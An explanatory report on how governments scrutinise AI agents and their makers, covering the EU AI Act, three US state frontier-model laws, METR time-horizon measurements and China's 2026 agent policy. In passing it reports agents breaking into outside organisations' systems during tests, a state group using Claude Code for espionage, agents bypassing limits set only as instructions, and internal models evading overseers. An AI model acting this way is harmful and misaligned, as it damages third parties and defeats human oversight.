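# Government oversight of AI agents and the firms that make them: autonomy, access and strategic value as grounds for scrutiny

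## What AI agents are and how governments come to scrutinise their makers

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human direction. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides whether to act on it, while an agent also takes the action, such as sending an email, changing a booking or editing a file. These actions bring agents under laws on data, payments, consumer rights and national security, many of which predate the sale of such products.

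Definitions of AI agents vary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus, but it lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Its guidance covers only agents built on generative models. EU law has no definition of an agent, according to the European Commission's help page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, while China has had an official one since May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, has the broadest of these definitions. It includes even recommender systems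 if they can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria to decide which products to catalogue. A product had to be able to do most of a task without continuous input from the user, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things in its environment as well as read them, and handle vague or unfamiliar requests. Thirty products met these criteria and the further ones for impact and availability.

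### The parts of an agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment that clashes with a meeting.

The model reads the request and plans to check the calendar, open the clinic's booking page, look for a free slot, book it and confirm. But a model on its own only produces output, so the user would get a draft email to the clinic and have to send it.

The model runs inside a program that engineers call the harness, or scaffolding. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes it as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that turn a model into a working agent. The harness passes the model's chosen step to a tool, feeds the result back to the model and collects the next step, repeating this until the appointment has moved or the attempt has failed. If another patient takes the Tuesday slot first, the loop allows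 the agent to try again.

An agent acts through tools, which in this example are the calendar, the mailbox and a web browser. Some agents have a "computer use" tool that lets them click and type as a person would, so the clinic doesn't need to build a special connection for them. Memory holds what the agent has stored from earlier sessions, such as the clinic's name and the user's preference for mornings.

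Permissions determine which data, accounts and tools the agent may use. This user might let it read and change the calendar and read the mailbox, but not send email or make payments. If the clinic charges a fee for late changes, the agent has to stop and ask. IMDA advises organisations to enforce such limits through access controls in the software, since an agent can bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only as a written instruction to the model.

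IMDA also distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides and does without a person approving each step. An agent that can open every account its user owns but waits for approval before each click has broad permissions and little autonomy. One that can only rearrange a single calendar, but does so without asking anyone, has more autonomy but far fewer permissions. A data protection authority may worry about the first agent even though a person approves everything it does.

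Assessments of how autonomous agents already are depend heavily on the scale used. The DRCF uses five levels, places most deployments at the second or third, and describes the top two as largely theoretical. Staufer and colleagues also use five levels, but put browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet at the top two because the user cannot easily step in once a task has started. Much of the difference seems to come from how the levels are defined. The DRCF's third level already includes an agent that finishes a bounded job from end to end once the user authorises it, which is roughly what Comet does. An official's sense of urgency would therefore depend on which document they had read.

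### Who trains the model and who builds the agent

The company that sells the appointment agent probably did not train the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. A developer may therefore have built the model or only the agent. A deployer is whoever puts the agent to use or offers it to others. One firm can hold all of these roles.

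The split matters because many of the newest AI rules apply only to the firm that supplies the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another firm's model, EU authorities can regulate the model and the system separately. The model's supplier has duties concerning the model, the company that built the agent has duties concerning the system, and the deployer has a further set. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which require suppliers to keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These rules do not bind a company that only builds on someone else's model.

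For now, the AI Act requires fairly little of that company. The agent must not manipulate people in harmful ways, and people must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. Heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, which include agents that screen job applicants, start only in December 2027 or August 2028. Other EU laws, above all the General Data Protection Regulation, apply in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a firm's first task is to list everything its agent does, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects, because those facts determine which laws apply.

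The origin of an agent's model can also affect who supervises the agent. The AI Office oversees an AI system when the same firm supplies both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a platform or search engine that the EU has designated as very large. National authorities oversee most other systems. Two agents that book appointments in exactly the same way could therefore have different supervisors because one company trained its own model and the other did not.

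Anthropic has said that most policy discussion focuses on the model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, its tools and the environment in which it runs. A model company has an obvious interest in making that point, since it spreads responsibility to the firms that build on its products. But the Index supports it. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model, and the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues looked only at public material and ran no tests, so some companies may have tested their agents without publishing the results. Either way, an authority that examines only the model learns little about the permissions a customer's agent will have.

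### From ground to outcome

Official action against a firm runs through four stages. The ground is the feature of a product or firm that gives a government reason to scrutinise it. The trigger is the event or threshold that lets an authority use a legal power, such as a launch, a takeover, an incident or an amount of computing used in training. The instrument is the power the authority then uses, and the outcome is what happens to the firm or product.

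If the appointment agent starts offering dental insurance, the ground for scrutiny is that it now deals in a financial product. The trigger is that arranging insurance can fall inside the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. The instrument is authorisation by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The firm then either obtains authorisation or drops the feature.

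The conditions that trigger scrutiny can be a poor match for the concerns behind them. The DRCF gives the example of a retailer's assistant that looks up prices on other shops' websites. Depending on the facts, this could make it a search service under the UK's Online Safety Act, and the retailer would then have to assess the risk that customers encounter illegal content. An appointment agent that checked several clinics for an earlier slot might raise the same question.

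Scrutiny can also fail to begin because nothing in the law triggers it. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes no duty merely because a system is an agent. The European Commission considers autonomy and tool use, among other factors, when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

*Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, derives the main governance problems from five features of agents: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence on the environment and adaptability. These are all features of the product, but governments also act on facts about the company, such as how capable its models are and how valuable its technology is to a state. A firm can therefore draw their attention even when its product behaves well.

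Seven instruments recur. From the mildest to the most forceful, they are:

1. Guidance: an authority publishes what it regards as good practice and attaches no penalty. The IMDA framework is of this kind.
2. Information request: a firm must hand over documents or answer questions. The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models itself.
3. Designation: an authority puts a named firm into a category that carries extra duties, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can do with large technology firms.
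4. Licence: a firm may not offer a service until a regulator authorises it.
5. Fine: a firm pays for a breach, and the product often stays on sale.
6. Ban: a government prohibits a product, a use or a practice, sometimes for everyone and sometimes for one firm.
7. Order to undo a deal: a government makes the parties reverse a purchase, as China did when Meta bought Manus, the maker of a general-purpose agent. The power usually belongs to a foreign investment security review, in which a state examines an investment from abroad on national security grounds.

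The ranking is rough, because refusing a licence can close a business that could easily have paid a fine. Only guidance needs no trigger, so IMDA did not have to show that anyone had broken a rule when it published advice in May 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that its makers had launched with limited security controls.

### Stated, reported and inferred grounds

Governments usually make the outcome of their scrutiny public, but often not the grounds for it. A security review may end in a one-line announcement, and an investigation may stay confidential for years. The European Commission has opened channels through which individuals, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, and has promised to keep their reports confidential. This protects the people who complain, but outsiders may never learn what prompted a given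 inquiry. Lawyers, analysts and journalists then offer their own explanations, and guesses that are repeated often enough can be mistaken for findings.

Suppose a data protection authority opens an inquiry into the maker of the appointment agent. Its notice cites the handling of health information, which is a stated ground. A newspaper quotes two unnamed officials who say that ministers disliked the firm's foreign owner, which is a reported ground. An analyst then points out that the inquiry began a week after the firm turned down a government contract. The refusal is an inferred ground, supported so far only by the timing.

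These labels show who vouches for a ground, not whether it is true. An authority can state a respectable reason and conceal the real one, and an unnamed official can be right. But only a stated ground binds the authority in any way, because a company can challenge it in court and other companies can adjust to it, whereas they can do much less with a guess about motive.

Published concerns need the same care. The DRCF paper describes many ways agents could harm consumers, from price collusion to leaked emails, but it opens with a warning that readers should not take it as a sign of current or future policy. It shows what regulators are thinking about, but it is not evidence of why any of them later acted.

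### Why scrutiny rose in 2025 and 2026

Agents reached the general public in these years. Of the 30 products in the Index, 24 launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025, including browsers that carry out errands on the web. Tasks also grew longer. Mohanty notes that some vendors now claim their agents can work for weeks or months, though a vendor's claim is weak evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent for cyber espionage with little human intervention, and in 2026 agents under test at AI companies broke into the systems of outside organisations. By August the Commission was naming "AI acting outside human control" among the risks that had recently drawn public attention. Enforcement of the AI Act's model rules began that same month, but the timing was not a response to these incidents, because legislators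 had fixed the date in 2024.

Governments scrutinise AI agents and their makers mainly because of five features, and a different kind of authority tends to respond to each.

| Feature | What draws attention | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How powerful the firm's models are | AI regulators, such as the EU's AI Office |
| Autonomy | What the agent does without a person's approval | AI and internet regulators; data protection authorities where the agent makes decisions about people |
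| Access | Which data, accounts and systems the agent can reach | Data protection, cybersecurity and communications regulators |
| Spending | Whether the agent can buy, pay or advise on money | Financial and consumer protection regulators, such as the FCA and the CMA |
| Strategic value | What the firm or its technology is worth to a state | Foreign investment reviewers; defence and security ministries |

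## Laws that single out firms by the capability of their models

A law aimed only at the makers of very capable models needs a test that a firm can apply to itself, ideally before it has finished the model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) that computers perform to produce a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and the three states' is 10²⁶. A cluster that sustains 10¹⁹ operations a second reaches the first in about twelve days and the second in just under four months.

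A developer can estimate this figure from the size of its cluster and the length of the planned run, so it knows in advance whether a law will apply. But compute is only a proxy for capability. The EU's legislators acknowledged this in recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, which describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

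### The EU's two routes to "systemic risk"

The AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and a stricter set for the most capable of them, those that pose "systemic risk". Nannini and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model need not be near the frontier, as long as it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk.

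Models usually enter the class because of the amount of compute used to train them. A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The count includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning before release. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

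Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for such a decision: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The benchmark criterion covers the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, so both count in the decision, but only as properties of the model. The Act presumes a high market impact once the supplier has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

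Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a supplier can contest the presumption with evidence that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk despite its compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This option is likely to matter more over time, because the definition depends on the state of the art but the threshold does not change with it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies developing such models at a handful. As training runs grow, more models will pass 10²⁵ without being among the most advanced of their day. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, but the version of the law in force since July 2026 still has the original figure.

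Suppliers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how, and a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the process. Under the Code, a supplier must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model's capabilities suggest. It then tests the model, including with the tools and scaffolding that would turn it into an agent, and involves independent outside evaluators. Finally, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the supplier must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

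The tests with scaffolding bring agents under the rules for models, although a supplier can't foresee every combination of tools and permissions its customers will add.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a supplier for breaching them until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Enforcement starts with a request for documents and information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and can demand access to the model to do so. Stan (2026) reported in *EU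 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, gave the EU's AI Office more powers over AI systems, including agents, that a laboratory builds on its own model. The Office can open investigations, carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of a competition authority.

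As of late November 2026, the only one of these steps that the Commission was publicly known to have taken against model suppliers was requesting information. It sent the first request in August. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that such requests always come first and that investigations are possible.

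*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, a think tank, and others call for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also see a weakness in the threshold, because the heaviest duties depend on what suppliers declare about their own models, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Without such checks, a firm that reported 9 × 10²⁴ operations when it had used 1.1 × 10²⁵ would escape the presumption, and the Commission would have to notice for itself that the model was more capable than the reported figure implied.

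### Three state laws in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent law, so three states have written their own. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed that threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

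California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is a firm that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law can therefore apply before a model is finished. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual gross revenue.

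California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report for each model, with its release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with similar disclosures in the EU, which go to regulators. Large developers must also write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

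New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It also has a $500 million revenue threshold and imposes similar duties on safety frameworks, transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same two tiers. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a large developer's framework must explain how the firm sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, and manages the danger that a model used inside the company could get around its overseers. Bans on false statements about catastrophic risk and a duty to file disclosure statements start in January 2027. The requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports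 start in January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay independent third parties to audit their compliance every year, and must publish a redacted summary. This was the most contested part of the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that it would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). An auditor can check fairly easily whether a firm ran the tests its framework promised, but must use judgement to decide whether those tests were good enough, because the field has few settled standards. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless backed the law. Both already publish safety frameworks, so complying probably costs them less than it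 would cost a newcomer.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | Main duties start | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵, open to challenge | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Outside evaluators, under the voluntary code |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | January 2026 | No mandatory audit; developers disclose any outside evaluation |
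| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | January 2027 | Accounts conflict |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | January 2028 | Annual independent audit |

WTOP News reports that New York requires a developer to have a single independent audit when it first grows large enough to qualify. The report is doubtful, because Mondaq describes the Illinois rule as the first to require third-party audits of large frontier developers.

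### Measuring capability directly

A regulator might prefer to test what a model can do. Article 51 allows this, since it refers to benchmarks and lets the Commission add new ones. An obvious candidate is the "time horizon" published by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models.

METR collects tasks, mainly in software and related technical work, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on every task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a person needs, β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may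 finish them in minutes.

METR's time-horizon measurements have risen fast. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

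To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in the collection, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, and the estimate comes to depend on a few hard tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR could write longer tasks, but someone would have to work out how long they take people, and timing a week-long task may occupy a skilled person for a week.

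A regulator who set a capability threshold at 24 hours today could not reliably tell which models exceeded it. Models could be measured against a four-hour threshold, but the leading ones had passed it by early 2026. Corrections to the measurements can also change which models a law covers. In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling problem and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Under an eight-hour threshold, a model measured at nine hours could have dropped to 7.2 and no longer been covered, although the model itself had not changed.

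Scores also depend on the harness and on how hard the testers try to raise them, and a developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have little reason to try. METR's tasks provide little evidence about biology or manipulation, two of the four dangers in the EU code. Compute has none of these problems, but it misses improvements that come from better tools, better harnesses or cleverer training. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. The EU's arrangement is close to this, since a supplier can rebut the presumption with evidence and the Commission can designate a model that the filter missed.

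### Two firms under the four laws

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns several billion dollars a year. A hypothetical agent company, by comparison, has about 100 staff and $100 million in yearly revenue, and has never trained a model. It pays two laboratories for access to their models, adds its own harness and tools, and sells a general-purpose agent to consumers and businesses in Europe and the United States.

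| Test | Laboratory | Agent company |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Met | Not met |
| Designation under Annex XIII (EU) | Not needed | Applies to models, so it would fall on the company's supplier |
| Over 10²⁶ operations (California, New York, Illinois) | Met | Not met |
| Over $500 million in revenue (the same three states) | Met | Not met, and irrelevant without the compute |

The laboratory owes all the duties described above, and the agent company owes none. Growth alone would not change this. Even if the agent company's revenue rose tenfold to a billion dollars, the three state laws would not apply to it, because revenue matters under them only if a firm is a frontier developer. If 10,000 business customers in Europe used a model through the agent, they would arguably add to the model's reach under Annex XIII, but any designation would fall on the laboratory that supplies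 the model.

In the EU, an agent company could become a model provider by fine-tuning another firm's model, but under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 this happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Ordinary customisation uses far less. If the company trained a large model of its own, it would be subject to the compute thresholds directly.

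The EU's rules for AI systems do apply to the company. A breach of the ban on manipulative techniques can cost it up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It must also disclose that people are dealing with AI and put a machine-readable mark on the text, images or audio that its agent generates. Products on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Business customers may have labelling duties of their own. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's transparency guidelines of November 2026 define the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it.

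The largest uncertainty is over which agents count as high-risk, because the category depends on what a system is for. The same general-purpose agent can screen job applicants and order stationery. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

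If the final guidelines keep this reading, the agent company will have to choose before December 2027 between consistently ruling out recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses, and meeting the full requirements for high-risk systems. If a customer turns the agent into a recruitment tool anyway, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The agent company must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

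The three frontier laws in the United States affect the agent company only through its contracts with laboratories. The National Law Review expects audits, disclosures and incident-reporting deadlines to change laboratories' agreements with customers. The agent company could then get better information about the models it buys, or face more conditions on how it may use them.

### How the AI Act copes with agents

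Companies like this one are regulated mainly through the rules for AI systems, which Gardhouse and colleagues conclude are badly suited to agents. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy can be measured for a program that recognises images, because someone can label the right answers in advance. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct decision to measure it against.

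In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An agent can do most of a job well and still fail in a way that nobody could have predicted from an accuracy score.

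They find that the Act gives little attention to deliberate misuse, which the Code of Practice covers much more fully. Protection against misuse of the 100-person company's agent would therefore depend mostly on the laboratory that supplies its model. They also argue that the split between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action, and that governments lack the technical staff needed to oversee agents.

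The study is a legal analysis that nobody can yet check against enforcement, because the high-risk duties have not started. It concentrates on high-risk agents that run on a systemic-risk model, which leaves out many ordinary products. Two of its three authors work at The Future Society, which also signed the open letter calling for fuller enforcement. The point about accuracy holds regardless of who makes it, but the claim that enforcement will be slow and divided is a prediction.

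The European Commission has moved cautiously. When Virkkunen gave its first views on agents in November 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked it to clarify its position. He warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture an agent's autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition refers to outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and a booking or a deleted file arguably fits. The Commission has since taken the view that its existing definitions cover agents. It has also sought outside contractors to help evaluate agents' safety and security.

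The high-risk and transparency guidelines affect agents but are not specifically about them. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings outside interests into the process, met on 16 November 2026 and discussed agents as one possible subject for future advice. At the start of December, guidance specifically on agents therefore seemed unlikely to come soon.

### Model, use or firm

Behind these laws lies a disagreement about what governments should regulate.

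One argument for regulating models is that it is hard to act later. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop misuse of a model once people have access, and that the abilities can spread quickly. All three points favour checks at the source, which can also be more efficient. Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise the Act on other grounds, accept that a laboratory can stop a model from producing prohibited content more reliably than hundreds of agent companies can by each building the same filter.

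Supporters of regulating uses reply that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models but is less strict and relies mainly on disclosure. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, is closer to regulating uses. It puts duties on developers and deployers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, credit, insurance or a place in education.

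In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law should apply to a company because of facts about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Many concerns about AI laboratories are not tied to any one released model. For example, a laboratory may use unreleased systems internally, protect its model weights poorly, or have no manager responsible for rejecting risky plans.

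Existing laws draw on this idea. The $500 million threshold is a test of the firm, and Illinois requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use. The EU code regulates company management in more detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that suppliers of systemic-risk models must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

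The disagreement over whether to regulate models or their uses is largely about where serious harm is likely to come from. A rule on uses would apply too late to prevent harm from abilities that any user could exploit, such as skill at cyberattacks. But if most harm comes from connecting a decent model to the wrong accounts, a rule on models would not cover the firm that made the connection.

If the agent company's product misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files, a rule on models binds only the laboratory, which never saw the agent's permissions. A rule on listed uses does not apply either, because tidying a folder is not on the list. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it drafted the Act, that 85% of AI systems would fall outside all of the Act's requirements. A rule for firms that spend heavily on AI research would not cover a company with $100 million in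 revenue. Governments can also judge one firm at a time without a general threshold, as China did when it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, but other agent companies can learn little from such a decision about what they must do.

Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for moving oversight to the "orchestration layer", where agents plan, call on outside systems and interact with one another. This would cover agent companies, since orchestration is most of what they build. It would also need its own threshold, because even a retailer's assistant that checks stock and drafts an email has an orchestration layer. Neither the assistant's training compute nor its owner's revenue would show whether it needed scrutiny, so lawmakers would have to look at how far the agent acts alone and what it can access.

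## Rules that depend on how far an agent acts alone

China's government has tried to write rules of this kind. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published the *Implementation Opinions* on AI agents jointly with the state planner and the industry ministry. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), published the same day, an official justified the document by saying that agents' "high autonomy" and "elevated permissions" had brought security risks, including privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over what agents do.

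The Opinions came just over two weeks after China ordered the parties to undo the purchase of Manus. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, China Policy infers from this timing that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive, which would be a further ground for scrutiny. The official did not mention the purchase.

### Three classes of decision

The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Unlike the laws on frontier models, this definition has no threshold. It covers both a phone assistant that orders a taxi and a system that dispatches electricity, regardless of who trained the model or how large the firm is.

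The definition has no degrees of autonomy either. Those come in the sixth of the document's 38 points, which divides decisions into three classes:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously and to make the final decision about it, and the agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

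The clause does not classify any actual decisions. It calls for clear boundaries without specifying who should draw them, so a developer cannot tell from it whether an agent may send an email without being asked.

The word "authorisation" is also ambiguous. Enterprise DNA, in a commercial guide to the Opinions, takes it to mean that the user signs off each action before the agent carries it out. But a user could also authorise a category of actions once, for example by letting the agent answer any customer who asks about a delivery date. An agent that sends 60 such replies a day would need 60 approvals a day under the first reading and one in total under the second.

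The user's right to a final say over autonomous actions is hard to interpret. If the user has to approve an action beforehand, the agent is not acting autonomously. A right to reverse the action afterwards works for a calendar entry but not for an email that a customer has already read. Letting the user set limits in advance and switch the agent off when it misbehaves fits the idea of autonomous decisions best, but then the user's "final" say comes before the agent has decided anything.

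It is also unclear who counts as the user at work. An employee types the request, but the employer chooses the settings, owns the data and is responsible for the result. The clause does not specify whose instruction applies if an employee tells the agent to ignore a limit the employer has set.

### Sensitive sectors and the push for adoption

Point 11 of the Opinions sorts agents by where people use them and what effects they could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators decide which uses to permit, and can require firms to file their products, have them tested and recall them. Oversight of agents for entertainment and office work relies on self-assessment, reporting, the rules of the platforms that distribute agents, and industry self-regulation.

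The Opinions' division by sector has little to do with autonomy. An agent that only fetches information leaflets for a hospital works in a sensitive sector, while an office agent that can delete everything on a shared drive on its own works in a field the Opinions describe as lower-risk. A regulator could still treat the office agent more strictly because potential impact also counts, but the Opinions do not explain how to weigh impact against sector.

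The rest of the document mostly promotes agents. Ten of its 38 points deal with security and governance, four with technical foundations, and 24 with applications and the growth of the industry. The applications cover 19 areas, from factory scheduling and pest control to court paperwork and administrative approvals. The Opinions also propose app stores for agents and pilot projects in key sectors. They promote agents in healthcare, transport and public security, where the government also supports mandatory standards.

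The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the cabinet's policy for spreading AI through the economy, aims for adoption of "new-generation" smart devices, agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The target is not for agents alone, but it gives the three authorities a reason to avoid rules that slow adoption. One of them, the industry ministry, exists largely to help industry grow.

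Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which seems fair, though the Opinions place some uses under prior control. The government regulates agents, but it also promotes them and plans to use them in its own offices.

### Legal force

The Opinions are a policy document without the force of a law or regulation. China Policy quotes Wang Xinrui, a partner at the Chinese law firm Shihui Partners, who calls them a supporting document to the State Council's adoption policy and expects narrowly targeted legislation on typical risks to follow. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, also describes them as a policy document. The text supports this reading, since most of its verbs are "explore", "encourage", "support" and "study", and it sets no start date and no penalty for firms that ignore the three classes.

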